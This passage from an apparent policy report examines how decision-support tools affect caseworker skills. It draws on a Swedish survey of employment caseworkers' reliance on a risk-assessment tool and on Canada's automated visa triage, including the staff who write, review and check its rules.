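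Decision support tools can teach skills as well as replace them. Colorado's adjudicators built up their own banks of questions over many years. A tool that suggests similar questions gives a new deputy some of that experience in the first week, which could matter a great deal in a field that takes so long to learn. How much the deputy learns probably depends on the design. The deputy learns some law if the tool shows each question beside the provision that makes it relevant, but may learn very little if sending the question takes only a click.

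Research on skill loss comes mainly from other professions, such as aviation and medicine, and may not transfer well to benefit offices. An official who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, because most claimants do not appeal, whereas a pilot who lands badly without the autopilot knows at once. Without that feedback, officials could lose skill without noticing, but they may also have learned less from experience in the first place.

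A Swedish study examined how employment caseworkers with different amounts of experience use a decision-support tool. Sweden's public employment service introduced the tool in 2012 to identify people at high risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworker asks the jobseeker a set of questions on topics such as education and past unemployment. The tool then gives a recommendation on a four-point scale, from no need for early support to a probable need for it. Caseworkers may depart from the recommendation but must explain why in writing.

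Assadi and Lundin (2015), in *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, surveyed caseworkers in late 2013. Of the 3,000 they approached, 1,970 replied, and about 1,500 replies were usable for the main analysis. The table shows how the answers changed with experience, after adjusting for factors such as age, education and attitudes to policy.

| What caseworkers reported | All caseworkers | Change per ten years of experience | Men | Women |
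|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool always or almost always | 69% | −5 points | −11 | −4 |
| Considered its recommendation carefully | 70% | −4 points | −11 | −3 |
| Followed it in more than half of cases | 38% | −4 points | −7 | −4 |

Longer-serving staff used the tool less often, considered its advice less carefully and departed from it more. The change was gradual and showed no sign of levelling off after the first few years. It was greater among men, but Assadi and Lundin could not explain why.

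The researchers also interviewed 23 caseworkers and seven managers. Experienced staff said they had met so many jobseekers that they could quickly judge what someone needed. Some newcomers liked having the tool to rely on, and one said she would follow a recommendation she disagreed with unless she had something to support her own view. But another caseworker, with only about a year's experience, had already stopped feeling bound by the tool.

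In a separate survey, 82% of local managers thought it fairly or very important that caseworkers generally followed the recommendation, but in the interviews some regretted how much newcomers relied on it. One thought the timing was unfortunate because the tool arrived when the office had many new staff who could not yet make a professional judgement and "trusted too much" in it.

The differences between caseworkers are modest, and experience may not have caused them. The survey compared different people at one moment instead of following them over their careers, so the more independent caseworkers may have been the ones who stayed. When Assadi and Lundin left out everyone hired after the tool was introduced, the effects shrank slightly and two of the three were no longer statistically significant. The survey also relied on caseworkers' own descriptions of what they did.

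More importantly for the argument about skill, the study measured caseworkers' independence, not their accuracy. An experienced caseworker who ignores the recommendation may have noticed something the tool missed, or may be overconfident. Managers believed experience brought real ability, but nobody checked which jobseekers became long-term unemployed after a caseworker overruled the tool.

The results are compatible with both sides of the debate. If newcomers become independent despite using the tool from their first day, the fear of skill loss is exaggerated. But the most experienced caseworkers in 2013 had spent nearly all their careers without it. Their independence may have come from years of assessing cases unaided, experience that later recruits would lack. Repeating the survey now could help separate these explanations, because some caseworkers hired since 2012 have more than ten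 years' experience, all of it with such a tool. It would be even more informative to give them and their older colleagues the same cases, some with a wrong recommendation, and see who caught the errors.

### Rule writers, checkers and exception handlers

Decision support also creates work, because someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Officers at Canada's Beijing office wrote the first set for visitor visa applications from China. For work permits, experienced officers, lawyers, policy staff, data scientists and senior executives at IRCC review the rules before they take effect and regularly afterwards. The visitor visa model also needs retraining on newer cases, and the peer reviewers endorsed doing this every three months. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* states that staff control every update and that the system does not introduce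 new rules by itself.

Other staff check the results. IRCC's officers fully review some of the applications the system would have approved, and in Britain specialists examined samples of asylum summaries. Unlike ordinary caseworkers, these checkers have to look for patterns across files as well as reach the right answer in each one.

Automation leaves staff with the cases the software cannot finish. In Västerby, caseworkers contact people whose applications are too incomplete to automate. In Canada, an officer doing an admissibility check may find something that casts doubt on an eligibility approval. These cases require more legal knowledge than the routine ones did, so an agency that hires less qualified staff because software does most of the work may find that those staff cannot handle the rest.

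Dividing the work in this way can also separate the people who see an error from those who can correct it. Canadian officers who decide visitor visas cannot see the sorting rules. An officer who repeatedly finds ineligible people among the automatic approvals can reopen each file but cannot tell which rule led to the approvals. The rule writers could find the faulty rule, but only if somebody tells them about the pattern. An agency therefore needs a way for officers to report such cases, and targets that leave them time to do so.

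The new roles of writing and reviewing rules take experienced officers away from deciding difficult files and training recruits, and the agency will later need successors who know the law as well as they do. New officers could get practice on ordinary files by carrying out some of IRCC's full reviews of routine applications. However, a more experienced colleague would have to decide the same files independently for the reviews to remain a reliable check on the system.
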